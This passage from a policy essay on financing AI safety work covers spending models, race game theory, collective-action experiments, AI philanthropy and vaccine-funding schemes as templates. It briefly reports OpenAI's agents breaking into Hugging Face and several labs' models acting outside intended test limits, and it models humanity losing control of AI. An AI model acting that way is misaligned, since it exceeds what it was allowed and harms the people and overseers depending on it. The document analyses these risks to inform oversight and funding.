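
With every assumption at its baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of today's population. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random. The average was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

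These percentages look too high even by the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The cause appears to be that the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods.

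Using years for both has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% is then the correct figure for a 10% risk, and 8.3% is correct for a 5% risk. For any risk below about 2.4%, optimal spending in the baseline model is zero. There is still a case for large spending if the danger is as high as many researchers believe. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

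Even then, the answer can depend on how effective the spending is. At a 5% risk, recommended spending in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP if money can remove half of the risk, but zero if it can remove only a fifth. It is also zero if spending a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable part. Researchers have been surveyed about the size of the risk, and agencies have long experience of valuing lives, but there is hardly any evidence on how much risk a dollar of safety work removes.

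### A test for a single grant

An official with a modest budget does not need to know the ideal share of GDP. The first projects may be much more effective than the average dollar in Jones's model, so a few billion could be well spent even if a few trillion would not be. The official can work out how much a programme would have to lower the risk of everyone's death to be worth its cost:

$$\text{break-even fall in risk} = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{number of people} \times \text{value of a life}}$$

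If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, a $1 billion programme breaks even by lowering the probability that all of them die by about 1 in 3.4 million. This calculation excludes future generations and everyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the distant future.

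An aid agency or foundation would need a larger reduction in risk to justify the same spending, because it could save lives in poor countries instead. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post points out that some charities save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the AI programme would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 41,000 to save as many people in expectation. A proposal could therefore be good value for the US Treasury but poor value for an aid donor, even if they agreed on the facts.

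### Gan's model of computing power

Gan studies how much of its computing power an AI company should put into safety research. In his model, one company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. It uses 50% of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers. In this scenario, the chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI during those 18 months is 75%.

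A regulator then moves computing power from customers to safety research, and customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period. If the new split stays constant, safety research gets 14.8% of computing power and customers keep 35.2%. Doing more of the safety work early is better, because what researchers learn early reduces every later danger. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

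The two results describe the same improvement. Gan adds up the danger in each month to get a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

The extra safety research roughly halves the accumulated danger, *H*, whatever the starting point. *H* falls from 1.39 to about 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to about 0.15 in the second.

That halving follows from what Gan assumes about safety research. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that a much stricter safety regime would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that such a pause has this effect. He also assumes that half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share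 *s*. The speed of learning, compared with its original speed, is then

$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

so nearly tripling the safety share speeds up learning by only 36%. It still has a large effect because each bit of knowledge makes every later month safer. Safety knowledge never goes out of date in the baseline, the danger ends when the 18 months are over, and the regulator can see and enforce how the company uses its computers.

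Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), states, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." The fall from 75% to 51% therefore shows how much would be at stake if safety research worked as well as one group of forecasters thinks, but it cannot show that the research works.

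The model also implies a limit on what grantmakers can do, because the scarce resource is computing power inside the company and an outside grant does not change how the company divides it. Gan finds that the computing power should come from customers if they could use most of what is freed after the 18 months. Otherwise, some should come from capability research, which would slow development. In Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing is for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking computing power from capability research would sacrifice less.

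### What a gap can mean

A large gap between actual and worthwhile spending does not prove that anyone is free riding, because donors may be unable to find enough people to do the work. If they double a field's budget in a year and the number of qualified researchers hardly changes, much of the new money will go into higher pay. People who can choose grants well are scarce too. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had about two staff working on an expected $250 million in AI safety grants. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a debate on whether donors can find talented people to use the coming donations.

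Donors may also hold back because they don't know what works. A government isn't free riding if it turns down a safety project because nobody can say whether the project would reduce the risk. It may be waiting for better evidence, but that evidence is itself a public good, and there may be nobody willing to pay for it.

Finally, the gap may be a cost that companies have left to others, since a dangerous system creates a negative externality. Public money could reduce the risk, but it would also spare the developer the cost. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research.

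| Explanation for the gap | What an official would expect to see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Good projects with staff ready to start cannot find money | Shared funding |
| Too few researchers | Paid posts stay empty and salaries rise | Training, and grants that grow gradually |
| Unknown returns | Experts disagree about which projects reduce risk | Small trials with published results |
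| Risk imposed on others | Companies skip precautions that they could afford | Taxes, liability or safety rules |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The official can learn a lot by asking the large funders which projects they rejected for lack of money and which for lack of merit. Donations to AI safety will probably more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If strong applicants still can't find money then, that will be better evidence of a shortfall than any percentage of GDP.

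### The coming donations

Donors may soon have much more to give. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing IPOs, their first sales of shares on the stock market. By comparison, Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

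The $40 billion is for all causes. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than the total expected for 2026, but nobody has promised that share. Fortune describes AI workers giving to campaigns against factory farming. Coefficient has committed future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*. Donors may also give slowly. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that the new donors' yearly payouts will be closer to the minimum than the maximum.

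Anthropic made the largest new pledge. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The 5% would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion (Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026).

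Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). The next day the shares fell about 10% to $87.28 as investors sold AI stocks more broadly (Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026)). By 24 November they had dropped below the IPO price (Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026)).

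| Basis | Value of the company | Value of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoped for in October | $2 trillion | $100 billion |
| 20 November, counting shares the company may still have to issue | $1.6 trillion | $80 billion |
| IPO price | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion |
| 20 November, counting only shares already issued | $1.2 trillion | $60 billion |

The promise of extra shares makes the fund even more sensitive to the company's value. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion. If the company's value rose by half, to $2.25 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7%, and the fund would grow from $75 billion to about $158 billion. If the value fell by half, the fund would shrink to $37.5 billion.

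Even a large fund may not pay for much safety research. Anthropic wrote that it will keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company, and it gave the effects of AI on workers as an example of what the fund might address. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it is not subject to the US rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The founders' personal pledges to give away 80% of their equity, and the shares that staff have donated, are more likely to reach outside researchers, but each donor will decide separately where the money goes.

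The OpenAI Foundation's "AI Resilience" programme is closer to the official's purpose. It is one of the foundation's three priorities, next to life sciences and civil society, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026. But the programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

The foundation's wealth is mostly a 26% stake in OpenAI, which Olson valued at about $130 billion. That figure seems out of date, because investors valued the whole company at $852 billion in March 2026, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 상장 내년으로 늦추나?*), which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. The foundation can't spend either amount today. OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Since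 then, its sales have stopped growing and it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

One of the two listings behind Berger's $40 billion has happened, at a lower price than donors had hoped, and the other may be a year away. An official estimating a shortfall should count the money funders already have and treat pledged shares as possible future funding.

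### Scrutiny paid for with AI shares

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the non-profit Redwood Research as one of two main outside investigators. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still finances it. Stan puts Coefficient's grant at $36 million. He worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their valuations, meaning its budget will rise and fall with their share prices.

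This is not yet true of most of the money, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. It would become true if donations from AI founders and staff exceeded his. A crash in AI shares could then force evaluators to lay off staff just as companies short of cash were cutting their own safety work. Grantees have depended on one volatile fortune before. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried promised large sums to AI safety and related causes, and some of his grantees lost their funding when his exchange collapsed in 2022. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) reports that effective altruism, the movement he championed, is still dealing with his downfall.

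A donor who owns AI shares also has a conflict of interest, since a damaging report on the company could make the donor poorer. Evaluators may avoid certain subjects without anyone asking them to. In defence of such donors, people who have worked at these companies often understand the risks best, and some joined because they were worried about those risks. A donor who has already given the shares away has less to lose personally from bad news.

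Donors can reduce these problems by selling the shares soon after giving them, and by paying evaluators for several years in advance. An evaluator can also limit how much of its income comes from people connected to any one AI company. But evaluators would still depend on the same donors for their next grant.

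## Deciding whether money or restraint is missing

A grant may help with AI risks that nobody knows how to reduce, but other risks persist because developers skip precautions they already have. If a company cuts a six-week test to two weeks to launch before a competitor, a grant for a better test will change little. Mutual restraint is missing in that case, and in Barrett's scheme it does not need shared financing.

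### A race in numbers

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. Each can be careful or cut corners on safety. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, it wins 90% of the time. Each developer that cuts corners adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost both of them 150. Their average results are:

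| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −5, B gets 75 |
| A cuts corners | A gets 75, B gets −5 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Whatever B does, A gains 25 by cutting corners, and B is in the same position. So both cut corners and get 20 each, instead of the 50 each they could have had. Everyone else faces a 20% chance of disaster with no chance of the prize.

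In general, suppose that cutting corners raises a developer's chance of winning by *a* and the chance of disaster by *r*. The prize is worth *V*, and a disaster costs the developer *D*. If inspectors catch a share *d* of violations and the penalty is *L*, a developer gains by cutting corners whenever

$$aV > rD + dL$$

In the example there are no inspectors, so the comparison is between 40 and 15.

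Now suppose a fund pays for research that halves the danger from cutting corners. The chance of disaster falls from 20% to 10%, a worthwhile reduction. But both developers still cut corners, and each now gains 32.5 by doing so because the risk is lower. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly concludes that risk compensation by states can offset gains in safety.

To pay developers to be careful, the fund would have to offer each of them more than 25, a quarter of the prize. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, that would be more than $250 billion per developer, while donors will probably give AI safety about $1.8 billion in 2026. Such payments would also reward companies for threatening to be careless, and the fund would still have to check that they kept their promises.

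### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If its safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A larger *µ* makes winning depend more on capability and less on cutting corners.

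All the teams in a race mind losing equally. Their "enmity", *e*, is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity therefore both increase the danger. There are similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

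| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team may take risks to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it can see a rival close behind. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the race, as the third row shows.

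In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. In their main example, knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Public knowledge can calm a race by showing a weak state that it has no chance, but it can also show two strong ones that they are nearly level.

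Information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers an example of each. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four, against its 40. Better information might have prevented that rush. The launch of Sputnik, however, spurred the Americans on by showing them that they were a close second in space. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they were picked to fit the model and cannot test it.

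Safety falls further when the loser can also cause a disaster, as when both sides run dangerous tests. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. In the version of their model where neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, if enmity is at its highest and both sides' precautions count equally, each side takes half as much care as it would if only the winner's precautions counted.

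Developers can use published capability scores to see how close their rivals are, which gives funders of evaluations a reason to be cautious about rankings when a race is tight. It is a weaker reason to withhold warnings about dangerous capabilities, because outsiders need those warnings to protect themselves. The models also leave out agreements. Two rivals that can see each other's precautions, as well as their capabilities, may be able to agree that each will show restraint if the other does.

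*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The weaker side gives up a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides can have reason to keep the pact without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of winning are high, this holds only for certain gaps in capability between them. The leader could include shared research in its offer.

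### Experiments on preventing a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people would pay to prevent a catastrophe when each could leave it to the others. They gave students in groups of six €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. Students kept their remaining money if their group's contributions reached €120, but risked losing it if they fell short. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and reuses this design.

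Ten groups played at each level of risk. A player's fair share was €20.

| Chance of losing the rest | Kept after paying a fair share, if the group succeeds | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Paying €20 to avoid a 10% chance of losing €40 is a bad bargain, so the bottom row doesn't really show a failure of cooperation. The top row is more worrying, because half of the groups missed the target even though everyone stood to gain from reaching it.

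Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg got better results in 2012, but not when they hid the danger point from players. They divided 400 students into groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of the game. Each student had 20 chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players 5 cents, but if a group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could propose a target and pledge an amount before they decided how much to contribute.

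Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Players proposed a group total that was too low to be safe, pledged less than their share of it, and then gave less than they had pledged.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose each of the ten players gives 15 chips and the threshold is 150. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents, since the chip would have paid back 5 cents, but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back a chip still saves 95 cents but raises the chance of losing the €15 by only one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average. The free-riding problem therefore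 returns, because a chip is worth €2 to the ten players together but only 20 cents to the player who pays €1 for it.

A little uncertainty about the threshold does not harm cooperation. In their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that collective action would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near that level. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the change occurs when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide. Research that narrowed the range from 20 chips to 10 would therefore make holding back unprofitable, but narrowing it from 100 to 50 would not.

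Experiments in which students play for €20 or €40 don't show how often governments will cooperate. The players were equal, anonymous and spending their own windfall. States differ enormously in power, deal with each other for decades, and can punish one another, while company leaders answer to investors. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier and shareholders probably make it harder, so the overall effect of these differences is hard to predict. Players also had no reason to doubt that the danger was real, because the experimenters had told them the rules.

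The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions. Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned students to the versions, so the collapse can be attributed to the hidden threshold. This is a reason to doubt that fear of an AI catastrophe will be enough, because nobody knows what level of capability would be dangerous, or whether there is a single such level. Talking may help a little. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could share how they felt about the game and its prospects, though this didn't change the behavior of committed free riders.

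### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk*). Amodei proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

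We would expect this from developers in the race above. Each would prefer 50 to 20, so each can sincerely want everybody to slow down while still cutting corners itself. A company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would say the same thing, so the statements alone don't show which companies are sincere. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves.

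A government could turn the wish into a rule, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, and wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he is right, *V* is enormous and restraint means giving up a great deal. But the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) points out that his administration reviews models before release, under a scheme that is voluntary in name.

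AI was also on the agenda for Trump's summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, in the last full week of September. In the German Marshall Fund article, written just before the summit, Dylan Welch advised low expectations because the two governments had different priorities and earlier talks had produced mostly frustration. He thought they could still start building communication channels to use when the dangers became harder to ignore. Both countries had recent reasons to want them, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had all acted outside the intended limits of tests. A channel would help the two governments warn each other about such incidents but would not oblige either to slow down.

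### What to limit, and how to measure it

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the more specific proposal that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

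Their suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance every time has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower figures. Perplexity takes little computation, and rivals can compare their figures if they use the same text and divide it up in the same way.

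Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

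The disagreement is about measurement, which money can improve. An agreed limit would also give developers the known threshold that Barrett and Dannenberg's groups needed, but it would only be a substitute for the real danger point. A player who missed a known threshold in the experiment lost €15 at once, whereas a company that exceeded an agreed limit might suffer nothing and win customers. The limit would need a penalty, such as the trade restrictions that enforced the ozone treaty.

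*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals, most of which would regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them. Computing power has the advantage that it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers, so outsiders can count it and governments can withhold it. But the threshold where regulation would start ranges from 10²¹ operations in one proposal to 10²⁵ in another, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals would let only a joint international laboratory train models above a second threshold, and some would ban training altogether above a third.

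Any such limit goes out of date. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁵ operations will permit a model as capable as one that would previously have needed eight times as much computing. One of the proposed treaties would therefore have its members review the limit at least once a year.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend using a computing threshold to decide which models need close oversight. Above it, a network of AI safety institutes would audit the models, the developer's security and its management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The audit is the weak point, because they describe evaluation as an immature science, and the UK institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. An institute that paused a model would often be acting on doubtful evidence, against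 a developer with a great deal to lose.

### Research that makes restraint easier

The developers' choice depends on the prize, *a*, *r* and *d*, and research can change the last three. It can lower *a*, the advantage of cutting corners, by making precautions faster and cheaper. In the two-developer example, both become careful once a careless developer's chance of beating a careful one falls below 65%. Shortening a six-week safety test to one week without making it less reliable may therefore do more good than making the six-week test slightly better. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

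Research on verification raises *d*, the share of violations that inspectors catch. If nothing else changes, the penalty in the example must exceed 25 if inspectors catch every violation, 50 if they catch half and 100 if they catch a quarter. Governments are unlikely to agree on a penalty as large as the prize, so better detection could determine whether an agreement is possible.

Evidence about the danger affects developers' estimates of *r*. If they underestimate it, a convincing demonstration could make them more careful without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to identify evidence that would persuade policymakers, then design a practical test that could produce it. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons. Such a trial could also show that the danger is smaller than people fear,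 in which case restraint would not be worthwhile.

None of this works if the advantage of winning is large enough. A grant also can't make a company give safety research more of its computing power, the scarce resource in Gan's model. Verification tools are useless without an agreement to verify, so an official might reasonably hesitate to spend $50 million on ways to check a treaty that the American president doesn't want.

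Methods of checking what happens inside a data centre are still worth funding now because they could take years to develop and test. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments would then want limits within weeks. If nobody has paid for the methods beforehand, governments will have to choose between an agreement they cannot check and no agreement. The official can ask grant applicants to try their methods with at least one developer or government now, because a method tested only in the laboratory may fail in a crisis.

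## Pandemic preparedness as a financing model

If governments want to inspect data centres during a crisis, someone has to pay to develop the inspection methods beforehand. Vaccines have the same problem, because they take years to develop and few buyers will pay for one against a disease that is not spreading. Health funders have tried several solutions, and an AI fund could borrow from four of them.

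| | CEPI | Pneumococcal vaccine commitment | Pandemic Fund | WHO influenza framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments and foundations | Five governments and a foundation, on top of the normal price | Governments and foundations | Companies that make flu products |
| What triggers payment | A successful proposal, then progress | Delivery of a vaccine that meets the specification | A successful application from poorer countries | Use of WHO's laboratory network |
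| Who decides | CEPI's board and staff, with scientific advisers | An independent committee | A board of donor and recipient countries, with technical advisers | WHO, with an advisory group |
| What the money buys | Research on vaccines | Doses | Surveillance, laboratories and trained staff | Preparedness in poorer countries |
| How others benefit | Contracts require access and publication | Companies supply poor countries cheaply for ten years | Other countries get earlier warnings | Companies reserve some pandemic products for WHO |

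### CEPI's research grants

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) began in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people. It pays companies and institutes to develop vaccines that the market neglects. For example, CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) announces up to $16.5 million for the Egyptian company Minapharm. The grant covers laboratory work and a first human trial of a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. CEPI was already backing four other candidates, to improve the odds that one would work.

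In return, CEPI asks for rights over the results. The O'Neill Institute's *Equitable Access Review of CEPI’s Chikungunya Partnership Agreements* (2025) examines four of its contracts for vaccines against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that can cause years of joint pain. Their main terms were:

- a "public health licence", which lets CEPI use a project's data and technology to get a vaccine made for an outbreak;
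- a "trusted collaborator", named by the developer, that can take over if the developer cannot deliver;
- in some contracts, a year's stock of doses that CEPI can send to an outbreak;
- affordable prices in poorer countries, and in some cases a share of the revenue from rich ones;
- submission of trial results for publication within 12 months of a study's end.

The contracts defined "outbreak" differently, and some gave CEPI no right to a stock of doses. One appeared to let the developer seek a court order against CEPI's use of the licence.

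In November 2023, a vaccine from this programme became the first against chikungunya to be licensed in the US. The reviewers, whom CEPI had commissioned, thought other funders were unlikely to have produced one aimed at the regions where the disease is common. US regulators suspended the licence in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects.

CEPI had invested $2.25 billion by the time of a midterm review, including about $1.4 billion for COVID-19 (CEPI, 2025). The independent reviewers found real progress on several vaccines but also a substantial underspend, which they blamed partly on over-optimistic projections. Management replied that its spending estimates had tended to be accurate and that some activities had been delayed. The reviewers also found that fundraising in 2022 had limited success, and they could not yet confirm that CEPI's work was leading to its larger goals as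 planned.

CEPI is seeking $2.5 billion for 2027–2031. In May, the European Union committed €73.7 million and Singapore $12 million (CEPI, 2026). In September, Norway pledged $106 million and the UK up to $134 million (CEPI, 2026). Together, these pledges cover roughly an eighth of the target.

An AI fund could write similar contracts. Suppose it gives a start-up $10 million to build a tool that monitors AI agents, and a large developer then buys the start-up and stops selling the tool to competitors. A licence like CEPI's would let the fund hand the code to another team. The contract would need to specify exactly what triggers the licence, because the parties would otherwise argue about it during an emergency.

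Grants of this kind suit early research, since the fund doesn't have to specify the result in advance. But the fund bears the cost when a project fails. It may also struggle to spend the money well, as CEPI did when it took on more than its management could handle.

### Who got COVID-19 vaccines first

CEPI, WHO and Gavi (an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines) led COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and share them among countries. According to CEPI, COVAX delivered two billion doses to 146 countries and saved an estimated 2.7 million lives in the poorer ones. But poorer countries did not get the vaccines in time. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers early, and in 2021 India restricted exports from COVAX's main supplier.

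An external review, reported by Devex, credited CEPI with a "nuanced, robust commitment to equitable access" in its COVID-19 contracts but recommended changes to its governance and agreements. Even good contracts were evidently not enough to secure equitable access, because a funder that has paid for part of the research has little power over a government that stops exports, or over rich buyers who have already reserved the first doses. In its *Equitable Access Framework* (2023), CEPI acknowledges that the existing system struggled to produce fair outcomes. An evaluation published by Gavi recommends that countries organise access multilaterally again in the next pandemic.

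AI safety software would not run short in this way, because every country can have a copy, but evaluators' time would. If ten governments ask one institute to test a dangerous model in the same week, most will have to wait, and the institute's own government will probably go first. Countries that share the cost of an evaluator should therefore agree beforehand on whose requests it will handle first. They could also pay it to keep some staff and computing power free for emergencies, which would be the nearest equivalent to a stock of doses.

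### Promising to buy a vaccine

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that companies have not finished developing. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, explain it as a solution to a "hold-up" problem. Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to develop and $2 a dose to make. Once the company has spent the $500 million, a buyer can offer $2.10 a dose, and the company does better by accepting than by selling nothing. A company that foresees this will not develop the vaccine. A binding promise of a higher price, made before the company invests, removes the risk of such a low offer.

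Donors tried this with pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia. GHTC's *Exploring the role of the US Government* lists the donors as Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the UK and the Gates Foundation. They committed $1.5 billion to the scheme, which began in 2009. A WHO specification described the vaccine they wanted, including which strains it had to cover, and an independent committee judged whether each product met the specification.

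Companies had to promise ten years' supply at no more than $3.50 a dose, which Gavi paid with a contribution from the recipient country. Donors topped up the price of the first doses to $7, according to Gavi's description of the process. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 50 million a year was entitled to a quarter of the donors' money, or $375 million. That covers the $3.50 top-up on 107 million doses, about 21% of the 500 million the company would supply over ten years.

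By 2020 the programme had reached about 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. These benefits came from the vaccine, and it is much harder to say what the promise added. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline were about to bring their vaccines to market when the scheme began, and they received most of the subsidy, according to The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020). The promise can hardly have prompted their research, but it may have persuaded them to build more factory capacity for poor countries. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, did not receive WHO approval until December 2019. Gavi then awarded it $75 million of the remaining $262 million.

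The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that donors paid too much. The designers did not know what the vaccine cost to make and had too few people with industry experience. The campaign thinks that with better information, the designers might have set a price ceiling below $3.50 that still attracted manufacturers.

Kremer and colleagues found that the best design depends heavily on how close a product is to completion. If the product is almost ready, donors mainly need to secure enough supply. If it is years away, the promise has to be large enough to pay for research that may fail.

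### A purchase commitment for an AI safety tool

Donors could not sensibly promise to buy "alignment". They would have to specify what evidence shows that a very capable system has acceptable goals, and a system might behave well only while the judges were testing it. A tool for verifying an agreement is easier to specify. Suppose donors want a device that tells inspectors whether a data centre is training a large model or only serving customers, without revealing the model. They could offer these terms:

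- The supplier charges governments $20,000 per device, which is what each one costs to make. Donors add $80,000 for each of the first 500, or $40 million in total.
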